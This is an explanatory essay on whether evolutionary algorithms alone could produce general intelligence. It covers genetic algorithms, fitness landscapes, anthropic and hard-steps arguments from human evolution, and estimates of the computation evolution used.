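# Can evolutionary search by itself produce general intelligence?

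## What evolutionary search is, and what "by itself" can mean

Evolutionary search uses a computer to find solutions by imitating natural selection. The program, called an evolutionary algorithm, keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes varied copies of them, and lets the better-scoring candidates leave more copies. The idea is as old as the computer (Eiben and Smith, 2015, *From evolutionary computation to the evolution of things*). In the 1960s the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg used a version of it to tune airfoils, and John Holland at the University of Michigan invented the "genetic algorithm", at first to study adaptation rather than to solve engineering problems (Mitchell, 1996, *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*). Evolutionary algorithms have since produced useful designs, including an antenna that flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft.

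Designing an antenna is a narrow problem, but some researchers expect the same procedure to produce general intelligence because natural selection already did so in humans. Others reply that evolution had resources no computer will match, or that nobody could define the score such a search would need.

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including new ones, at about the human level. This working definition is disputed. Clune (2019), who proposes algorithms that would generate general AI automatically in *AI-GAs*, settles for "AI as smart or smarter than humans" and does not debate whether general intelligence exists. Researchers have also proposed formal measures, which matter later because a program can only select for something it can score.

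### One generation by hand

Mitchell gives an example small enough to follow on paper. Each candidate is a string of eight bits, and its score is the number of ones in it. The best string is obviously 11111111, but the mechanics are the same as in a serious application. The program starts with four random strings and scores them.

| String | Score | Chance of selection per draw | Expected selections in four draws |
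|---|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | 17% | 0.67 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | 50% | 2.00 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | 8% | 0.33 |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | 25% | 1.00 |

The program then selects parents at random, with each string's chance of being drawn proportional to its score. In Mitchell's run, the four draws pair B with D and B with C. String A outscores C but, by chance, leaves no offspring.

The next step is recombination, or crossover. With probability 0.7, the program cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the pieces. Cutting B and D after the first bit yields 10110100 and 01101110. By chance, the program leaves B and C uncut, so their offspring are exact copies.

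The last step is mutation, in which each bit flips with a probability of one in a thousand. At that rate, 32 bits would produce one flip in about thirty generations, so Mitchell lets two bits flip for illustration. The string 10110100 becomes 10110000, and the copy of B becomes 01101110. The new population has scores of 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average has risen from 3 to 3.5, even though the best string, with six ones, has disappeared.

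The four starting strings held 12 ones between them. The four selected parents held 16, because B counted twice. Recombination moved ones between strings without changing the total. Both mutations happened to turn a one into a zero, which lowered the total to 14. All of the improvement in this generation therefore came from selection, and mutation only did harm. But all four starting strings end in a zero, and selection and recombination can never put a one in that last place. They work only with what the population already contains, so anything missing has to come from mutation.

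The program now repeats the cycle with the new strings, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more. The speed of this kind of search is easier to work out for an even simpler algorithm with one parent and one child. The program copies a string of *n* bits, flips each bit in the copy with probability 1/*n*, and keeps this child if it scores no worse than the parent. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) proves that the expected time to reach all ones grows no faster than *n* log *n*. If *s* bits are still wrong, the chance that the next child corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is at least *s*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. The average wait for the next improvement is therefore at most *en*/*s* tries. Adding up these waits from *s* = *n* down to *s* = 1 gives an average total of at most about 60 tries for eight bits and about 1,400 for a hundred.

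There are about 10^30 strings of a hundred bits, but the search takes only 1,400 tries. It is that fast because each correct bit raises the score regardless of the other bits, a property many problems lack.

### Landscapes, local optima and deception

The fitness function is the rule that assigns the scores. In the example it was "count the ones". For a search among proteins, Mitchell suggests scoring each sequence by how little energy it would take to fold it into the desired shape. Eiben and Smith observe that the fitness function is the only part of an evolutionary algorithm that depends on the problem, apart from how the program represents candidates. The designer therefore has to use the fitness function to specify what the search should find.

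A fitness landscape is the set of all candidates with their scores, arranged so that candidates one variation apart are neighbours. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) formally defines it as the set of candidates, the fitness function, and the rule for which candidates count as neighbours. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the picture in the early 1930s, with height representing fitness and adaptation as a walk uphill. In Mitchell's smallest example, the string 00 scores 0.7, 01 scores 1.0, 10 scores 0.1 and 11 scores 0. From 10, flipping one bit leads up to 00, and flipping another leads up to 01, the highest point. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* includes a warning against imagining rolling countryside, which has two directions of travel, because these search spaces have vastly more, and even an eight-bit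 string has eight neighbours.

A local optimum is a candidate that no neighbour beats. The term is mostly used for candidates that are not the best overall, because a search that takes small steps and never accepts a worse candidate will stop there. According to Eiben and Smith, an evolutionary algorithm is less likely to get stuck than many other methods because it keeps a whole population and chooses parents partly by chance, but they add that nothing guarantees an effective search.

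Deception is worse than a stray local optimum because rising scores lead the search away from the solution sought. Suppose the programmer changes only the score of 00000000 in the eight-bit example, setting it to 9. From nearly every other string, more ones still means a higher score, so the search climbs to 11111111, scores 8, and stays there. To reach the 9, all eight bits must flip at once. In the one-parent algorithm, the chance of that is one in 8^8, or about one in 17 million per try. For a string of a hundred bits, it is one in 10^200, which is too small for more computing power to help. Clune distinguishes deception from a sparse score, which is flat over most of the landscape and gives the search no direction.

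### Fitness in nature

The word "fitness" comes from biology, where it means an organism's chance of living to reproduce, or the number of offspring it has. Eiben and Smith point out that in an evolutionary algorithm fitness exists before reproduction and drives it, while in nature an observer can measure it afterwards. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same point about worlds in which programs compete for a limited resource to survive and copy themselves. Such a world has no fitness function, and fitness emerges from which programs persist.

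Natural fitness also shifts, because how well an organism does depends on the others around it. Faster predators, for example, change which traits help prey survive. The fitness landscape therefore deforms as the population moves across it, which is why Mitchell calls the picture of a fixed landscape biologically unrealistic.

So a programmer who wants to evolve intelligence has two options. One is to score candidates for intelligence and breed from the best. The other is to build a world where programs live and reproduce without being scored, and hope that intelligence helps them survive and reproduce. Only the second resembles evolution on Earth, where intelligence was not the goal of any step.

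### Selection and gradient descent

Most current AI systems are trained by another method, gradient descent. A neural network consists of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on examples, measures its error, and uses calculus to find the slope of the error for each weight, which is how much the error would rise or fall if that weight alone increased slightly. It then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, which makes the method practical for large networks.

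Selection has much less information to work with. Eiben and Smith note that selection operators use only fitness values. If a network with a million weights scores badly, gradient descent has a million slopes to act on, while an evolutionary algorithm has one number, from which it can't tell which weights were at fault. To recover the slopes by trial, a program would have to nudge each weight in turn and score the network again, about a million times for one step. Modern "evolution strategies" use less computation by scoring many random perturbations of all the weights together and moving toward the better ones, which amounts to following a rough estimate of the slope.

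In exchange, selection works where there is no slope to follow. A bit either flips or does not, a computer program with one character changed may fail to run, and a simulated animal either reproduces or does not. Eiben and Smith concede that evolution is "a slow learner", but they say evolutionary algorithms handle such jumps competitively, along with noise and multiple local optima, if the computing budget is large enough.

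Gradient descent is also vulnerable to deception. Like evolutionary search, it follows a measure of success, so if that measure slopes away from the goal, gradient descent will move away from the goal too, probably faster. The two methods differ in how much information they get from each trial.

### Three readings of the question

"By itself" is the slippery part of the question, and people who disagree about evolution and AI are often answering different versions of it.

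The strictest reading, selection alone, allows only random variation and selection from a simple start, with no other learning method or trained model supplied. Human evolution fits this reading, since nobody supplied the first nervous systems with a way to learn and selection had to produce it. On computers, selection alone had a poor record for a long time. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) searched the literature and found no program that had evolved from scratch, without human help, and would have taken an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. One system he discusses needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi" (followed by some random characters), and 6,057,200 for one that printed "I love all humans". He acknowledges that this case is extreme but considers it typical of the field. He attributes the poor results to working programs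 being scattered through an enormous space, with no gradual path of improvement between them.

A looser reading of "by itself" allows evolution over learners. Selection is then an outer loop that shapes systems, which learn by another method within their lifetimes and are scored on what they can do after learning. Clune sees the same arrangement in animals, whose evolved brains do the learning. If a programmer supplies the inner method, evolution only has to improve the learner, not invent learning. Clune also points out that other algorithms can serve as the outer loop. A success of this kind would therefore leave open how much selection contributed.

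In evolution guided by a language model, a trained model proposes the variations, and selection keeps those that score well. Random mutations usually break a program. A model trained on human-written code can suggest changes that a programmer might make, which directly addresses the difficulty Yampolskiy identified. But the model is a product of gradient descent and a vast store of human writing, so evolution does not produce the system's results by itself in the strict sense.

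### Two claims to test

Those who doubt that evolutionary search can produce general intelligence rely mainly on two claims.

One is that it would take computing resources on the scale of natural evolution. Yampolskiy compares estimates of evolution's computation with the supercomputers of his day and concludes that the requirement far exceeds anything available or expected. The main dispute is whether an engineered search has to repeat all that computation or could skip most of it by searching more cleverly. Yampolskiy quotes the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who say that the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends crucially on how much computation this would avoid.

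The other claim is that no fitness function can pick out general intelligence, so extra computation would not help. Clune points out that there is no agreed definition of intelligence or way to measure it. Even if there were a measure, most candidates would get the same score. He uses an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which bacteria are bred for their results on IQ tests. Every candidate scores zero until something with roughly a child's intelligence has already appeared. Where scores did vary, selecting the higher ones would probably lead the search away from general intelligence.

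Clune argues for open-ended search, in which the algorithm keeps generating new challenges along with systems that can meet them, and general intelligence emerges as a solution to one of them. So the second claim, even if it is true, rules out only selecting for intelligence by score. Evolving systems in a simulated world without a score remains an option. But that world has to be computed, and if it must be physically realistic, it could take far more compute than the minds inside it. Shulman and Bostrom remark that natural evolution had a realistic world "for free".

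## What human evolution shows about how hard intelligence is to evolve

Selection alone has produced general intelligence at least once, in human beings. The roboticist Hans Moravec concluded from this in the 1970s that machine intelligence should be within reach. He compared it to the early history of flight, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that flying was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the argument as two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

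Human existence shows that variation and selection can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard that was. Similarly, winning a lottery shows that it is possible to win, but not how many people lost.

### Two arguments from one fact

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that Moravec and Chalmers do not specify how engineers would build intelligence. Engineers might copy evolution or use another method, just as aircraft designers built wings that do not flap. Shulman and Bostrom therefore split the reasoning into two arguments that share their opening premises.

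| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fact | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same |
| What it implies about evolution | Producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | The same |
| Link to machines | What is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably do it before too long. | Computers will before long be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match the relevant work of natural selection. |
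| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence, by whatever method. | Genetic algorithms will produce it. |

Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms is about evolutionary search itself. It needs a premise about hardware, which Shulman and Bostrom doubt.

The argument from problem difficulty compares evolution with engineers. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treat evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence. Evolution has large populations and many generations, but random mutation explores only improvements close to what already exists. Engineers have theory and foresight, and they have achieved some things that are hard for evolution, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that confidence in engineers must rest on something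 other than evolutionary history. Someone confident enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that defeat blind evolution would not need the evolutionary argument.

Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, and most of Shulman and Bostrom's paper is about whether anyone can know that.

### Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios for how hard intelligence is to evolve. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life also produce human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

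Whether intelligence evolves often or rarely, a biologist on a planet where it did evolve would find that evolution had produced her ancestors. Nobody exists on the other planets to record the failure. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observations can come only from worlds that have observers. It applies however unlikely intelligence is to evolve, provided the universe is big enough for it to arise somewhere.

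Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would expect to find themselves on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is evidence that sonar is not so hard to evolve. The existence of people is not the same kind of evidence about intelligence, because nobody could find themselves on a planet without intelligence.

If Hard Intelligence is true, a perfect simulation of Earth's history with a new set of random mutations would almost certainly end without an intelligent species. The programmer would have to simulate one planet after another until intelligence evolved on one of them, and the computation required would grow with the number of planets.

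### A coin toss and two rules of reasoning

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. Nobody can see or contact the other rooms. One of these people knows all this and discovers that her room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

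One approach uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which observers should reason as if they were picked at random from their "reference class", the group of observers they count themselves among. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only ten of the thousand people are in those rooms, so her chance was 1 in 100. Her room number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so heads has a probability of 100/101.

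The other approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which observers should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before she learns her room number she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that her number is low then multiplies the odds of heads by 100, which makes heads and tails equally likely.

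The same reasoning applies when Hard and Non-hard Intelligence replace heads and tails. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever scenario is true, so human existence doesn't change the odds. Under SIA, human existence shifts the odds towards Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because about that many times more planets would have observers like humans if it were true. Even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, Non-hard Intelligence would still be favoured by 10^976 to one. Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Non-hard Intelligence is true.

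However, the self-indication assumption (SIA) most favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but usually takes billions of years, rather than the easiest possible evolution. Humans appeared some 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and they see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly on almost every planet, fewer observers would find themselves in that position.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to using SIA to conclude, without any fossil evidence, that intelligence was not hard to evolve. SIA also has the startling consequence that anyone who gives even a small probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. People who accept such results can also accept the conclusion about intelligence, but everyone else needs evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee we would observe.

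### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Because of the selection effect, anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve will find that human-level intelligence, and everything it required, evolved at least once among their own ancestors. The effect does not guarantee that anything similar evolved on other branches of the tree of life, so clever animals outside the human line provide indirect evidence about the difficulty.

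The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. Yet octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, and they remember, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and ravens last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which last shared an ancestor with humans about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection.

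Convergent evolution, the independent development of a trait in separate lineages, is evidence against one version of Hard Intelligence. In that version, the extremely improbable step came somewhere between the first simple nervous systems and brains capable of complex learning and tool use. If that step required a one-in-10^1000 accident, we would still find it in human ancestry because of the selection effect. But octopuses developed such brains separately, so they would have needed an accident of their own, and human existence did not depend on their having it. Evolving such brains from simple nervous systems was therefore probably not so hard.

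The steps before and after that stretch may still have been hard. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and in Shulman and Bostrom's account nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. The ancestral worm's cells may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible in all its descendants, and that feature may have been a fluke. Eyes depended on a shared inheritance of this kind. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies evolved very different eyes separately, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had.

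How much this shared luck matters for AI depends on whether programmers can bypass it. Shulman and Bostrom think favourable geology or an absence of meteor impacts is unlikely to correspond to any serious problem in AI design. They are less sure about neurons. Computer models predict the behaviour of individual neurons impressively well but might still lack something subtle that matters.

Octopuses, crows and elephants have evolved some intelligence, but no lineage except ours has reached the human level. These animals' brains may work by methods that do not scale up. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat humans at chess but cannot easily take on other tasks.

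The first species to develop technology may take over the niche and prevent others from appearing, which could explain the lack of a second human-level species even if such intelligence is not hard to evolve. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among humans' close relatives, and that humans then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals. Even if it did, Neanderthals were so closely related to humans that they would be a much less independent case of intelligence evolving than octopuses.

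According to Shulman's slides, the animal evidence leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. A hard step may separate chimpanzees, crows and octopuses from humans. Or their common ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain architecture that was unusually easy to extend.

### Hard steps and the deadline

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved, but it doesn't determine when, so the timing can also be evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used this timing to argue that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet.

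Carter compared the time evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers, if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely, with the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years. He saw no reason to expect the two to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics. If evolution typically took far less time than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared when the Earth was young, but they appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. Carter concluded that evolution typically takes far longer than the Sun's lifetime, and that humans live on one of the rare planets where intelligent observers evolved in time. Conversely, Shulman argues that if intelligence had appeared in the first one percent of Earth's habitable period, this would have been strong evidence that it evolves easily.

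Carter attributed the improbability to a small number of "hard steps", transitions that human evolution required but that would probably not happen within a planet's habitable lifetime. The other steps are easy enough that they can be ignored.

In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) uses an analogy to show how such steps would look afterwards. Many people each have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everyone fails, and the public hears only about the successes. In a typical success, the easy locks open quickly and the three hardest take about a quarter of an hour each, so their times don't show which was hardest. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that takes a million years on average would take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

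Suppose each of *n* hard steps has a tiny constant chance of happening per year. The chance of completing them all, in order, within a time *t* is then roughly the product of those *n* yearly chances times *t*^*n*, divided by a constant. Among planets that complete the steps within their habitable lifetime *T*, the fraction that had already finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*. The yearly chances cancel out, so the finishing time is evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were.

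Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so humans arrived about four fifths of the way through its habitable period. The formula then gives the share of planets that evolve intelligence at least as early as Earth did, among all those that evolve it at all.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets finishing by four fifths of the way through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
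| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

Earth's history is consistent with a handful of hard steps in human evolution, but not with a hundred. So the emergence of humans cannot have depended on a long series of unlikely mutations. Ordinary evolution must have been enough to get from one hard step to the next.

The same reasoning limits how many hard steps can be recent. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. If there were five hard steps and the last produced human intelligence, the other four would be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within those 6 million years is about half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the human lineage has passed at most one hard step since the split.

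The timing model limits the number of highly improbable steps, but it still allows one. Because difficulty cancels out of the formula, that step could be arbitrarily improbable.

The estimated number of hard steps has risen as estimates of Earth's habitable future have shortened. Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about another 5 billion years, and allowed only one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut the remaining time to between 1 and 1.9 billion years, which means humans evolved nearer the end of the habitable period and allows for more steps. Carter revised his figure in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), and Watson's (2008) best guess was four. These estimates assume that a step, once completed, is never undone. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall,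 extends the model to include disasters that undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom expect such setbacks to raise the estimate somewhat.

### A late arrival without luck

Mills and colleagues reject Carter's assumption that biological evolution and the planet changed on independent timescales. Earth's surface has changed enormously, mostly because of life itself, and for most of its history it could not have supported humans. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, 91 percent of the way through Earth's history to date. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, and were probably impossible until about 2.2 billion years ago. If each transition happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, humans evolved late because suitable conditions took a long time to develop,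 and no evolutionary step had to be hard.

The case for hard steps also relies on the main candidates, such as the origins of life, complex cells and animals, because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first lineage to make a transition may have filled the available niche and kept others from making it later. Or several lineages may have made the transition, and all but one died out without a trace. They give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done something similar. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, the origin of plants would look like a unique event.

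Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that each transition on its own might have been delayed until conditions were right. But the transitions are spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is about as long as the gaps between them. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, which Hanson thinks would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

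*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two accounts. It keeps the hard steps but adds periods after them in which the next step cannot happen yet, for example because oxygen is still building up. With about 1.5 billion years of such delays, Watson's best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. He counts the emergence of humans as one of them, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, but none did until humans. His candidates for the earlier steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the complex cell.

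This dispute matters less for AI than for the search for aliens. If Mills and colleagues are right, low oxygen held evolution back for much of its history, and a computer does not need oxygen. If Watson is right, the earlier hard steps were in biochemistry and cell structure, which a programmer can also skip. But a programmer cannot skip the step from clever animals to humans, and the evidence about that step is poor. The emergence of *Homo sapiens* is on all eight published lists of candidate hard steps that Mills and colleagues compiled. Yet they point out that tool use, problem solving, social learning and communication all exist in other species, so it is unclear what the step would consist of.

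The timing model also cannot detect one obstacle that is particularly relevant to evolutionary search. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a few designs can be scaled up to human level, and whichever design comes first occupies every niche and keeps the others out. Shulman and Bostrom note that most planets would then get stuck, while evolutionary milestones on the lucky ones would have ordinary dates. A population in an evolutionary algorithm can likewise settle on its first workable design.

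### Why selection often does not favour intelligence

Even where a path to better brains exists, natural selection may not favor them, because their drawbacks can outweigh their benefits. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. Greater intelligence can also mean slower maturation, which delays reproduction. Learning takes time to become useful, so it may bring little benefit in a dangerous environment where most animals die young. Shulman and Bostrom add that when selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays any later improvement that builds on it.

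In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doubts that general intelligence has proved a successful strategy. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years with little visible change, whereas *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already developed several means of destroying itself. Klotz also finds no sign that intelligence helped animals survive mass extinctions. The animals that survived the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago tended to be small, able to eat many kinds of food, and able to burrow or live in water. He cites a study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.

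The comparison with horseshoe crabs is lopsided because it sets one species against a whole group of related genera. Primates as a group are at least 55 million years old. Klotz also picks the lineages that have lasted longest, but plenty of simple organisms have gone extinct. He concedes that 300,000 years is too short a record to judge by, and that no species intelligent enough to do something about an asteroid has yet faced one.

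A more basic problem with using Klotz's evidence to judge how easily intelligence evolves is that he measures success by how long a species lasts. A trait can spread because it helps individuals survive and reproduce, even if it makes the species more likely to die out in the long run. Klotz draws this distinction himself and cites work by Sol and colleagues, who found that birds with relatively larger brains die at lower rates. Selection can therefore favour intelligence in some lineages whether or not it helps them last 100 million years.

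Mammals' brains grew larger after the asteroid impact, as mammals spread into the niches that the dinosaurs had left empty. If the impact made larger brains worthwhile, then elephants and humans both evolved large brains partly because of the same event, and elephants are slightly weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

A programmer can avoid some of these obstacles. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to constantly evolving parasites, and brains had to be useful enough to justify the energy they used. A programmer who scores candidates for intelligence can ignore energy use and select only for intelligence, but this requires a suitable score. A programmer who instead builds a world without scores and waits for intelligence to emerge faces the same tradeoffs as in nature, and has to make lives long enough, and problems varied enough,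 for the benefits of learning to outweigh its disadvantages.

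## How much computation evolution used

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on computers becoming fast enough to match the relevant work of natural selection. Several people have tried to estimate that work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The estimates are so large and uncertain that a factor of two hardly matters, so they are easiest to compare by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

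### Counting neurons

More than 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today. Shulman and Bostrom leave them out of their estimate because computers run on electricity, so a programmer doesn't need to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. If the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant evolutionary history covers less than a billion years. Shulman and Bostrom also count neurons rather than animals, because scoring the candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and scoring them for intelligence would probably mean simulating each brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

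There are about 10^19 insects. Many small ones may have only a few thousand neurons, but Shulman and Bostrom deliberately estimate high by assigning every insect the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 neurons. Multiplying by ten to include birds, mammals, tiny crustaceans and other animals brings the total to 10^25. Humans add very little to this, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

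The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. An extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and a model that also divides the cell into compartments takes a thousand to ten thousand times more than that. A model that treats whole groups of neurons as units could take a hundred or a thousand times less per neuron than the simple one. The estimates therefore range from 1 to about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.

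Shulman and Bostrom then imagine replaying a billion years of evolution in one year, a billion times faster than it happened. They conclude that this would take a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range follows from their inputs, since 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron × a speedup of 10^9 is 10^44 FLOP/s. The bottom does not, because the same calculation with the least computationally demanding neurons gives 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the figure they report.

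Shulman and Bostrom conclude that even a century of progress would not close the gap, which fits the corrected low end of 10^34 FLOP/s better than the printed 10^31. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they estimated that computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add fifteen orders of magnitude and reach about 10^31 FLOP/s, which roughly matches the printed low end but is three orders of magnitude below the corrected one.

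### Counting worms

Most of the later debate is about an estimate in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She forecast "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. One of her reference points, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans.

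Cotra estimates evolution's computation by multiplying three numbers. The first neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. She takes the nematode, a tiny roundworm, as the typical animal and assumes that 10^21 were alive at any time. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and she assumes that each worm does 10^4 FLOP/s, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. The result is 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

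Nematodes are a reasonable choice because large brains have been rare. Today's seven billion or so humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, do nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but for most of the past 600 million years there were no humans. Leaving out insects is a more serious problem. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that there are 10^24 insect neurons, which would match the nematodes' computation if each neuron did just ten operations per second.

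Cotra gives a total amount of computation, while Shulman and Bostrom give the speed of a machine that runs for a year. Multiplying their speeds by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year converts them to totals that can be compared with Cotra's.

| Estimate | All nervous systems, per second of evolution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neurons | 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
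| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 10^35 FLOP | 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Cotra | 10^25 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |

Cotra's total is within a factor of three of the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, though this is partly a coincidence, since they counted different animals. The range extends ten orders of magnitude above that low end entirely because we don't know how much of a neuron's detail matters. The same uncertainty affects estimates for a single human brain. One method in Joe Carlsmith's report for the funder Coefficient Giving gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

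### Attempts to correct the anchor

The most common objection to Cotra's figure is that it omits the computation needed to simulate the environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that neurons respond to stimuli, so simulating them also requires simulating what the animal sees and touches. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's work, adds that rerunning evolution would require simulated bodies to connect brains to their surroundings, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution searched.

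In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected such objections and calculated how much each would change the total. They also list two estimates by Ege Erdil, one based on the energy Earth receives and one that allows for luck, and an estimate by the blogger Meandering Moose based on simulating individual atoms.

| Revision | Reasoning | Total in FLOP |
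|---|---|---|
| Sempere, simple world | A computer able to run the game Minecraft, left on for a billion years, adds 5 × 10^27. | Still 10^41 |
| Sempere, realistic atmosphere | A supercomputer running an atmospheric simulation for as long adds 4 × 10^29 or more. | Still 10^41 |
| Lin | Add a world, bodies and a wider range of brain designs. | Higher, but no figure |
| Meandering Moose | Simulate every atom in 10^10 people, then multiply by a million for other life and the environment. | 10^60 |
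| Erdil, energy | Convert the energy Earth receives into computation, with large discounts. | 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, energy | Convert it at the efficiency of a human body or brain. | At most 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 |
| Erdil, luck | Earth may be one of the few planets where intelligence evolved. | 10^41 to 10^47 |

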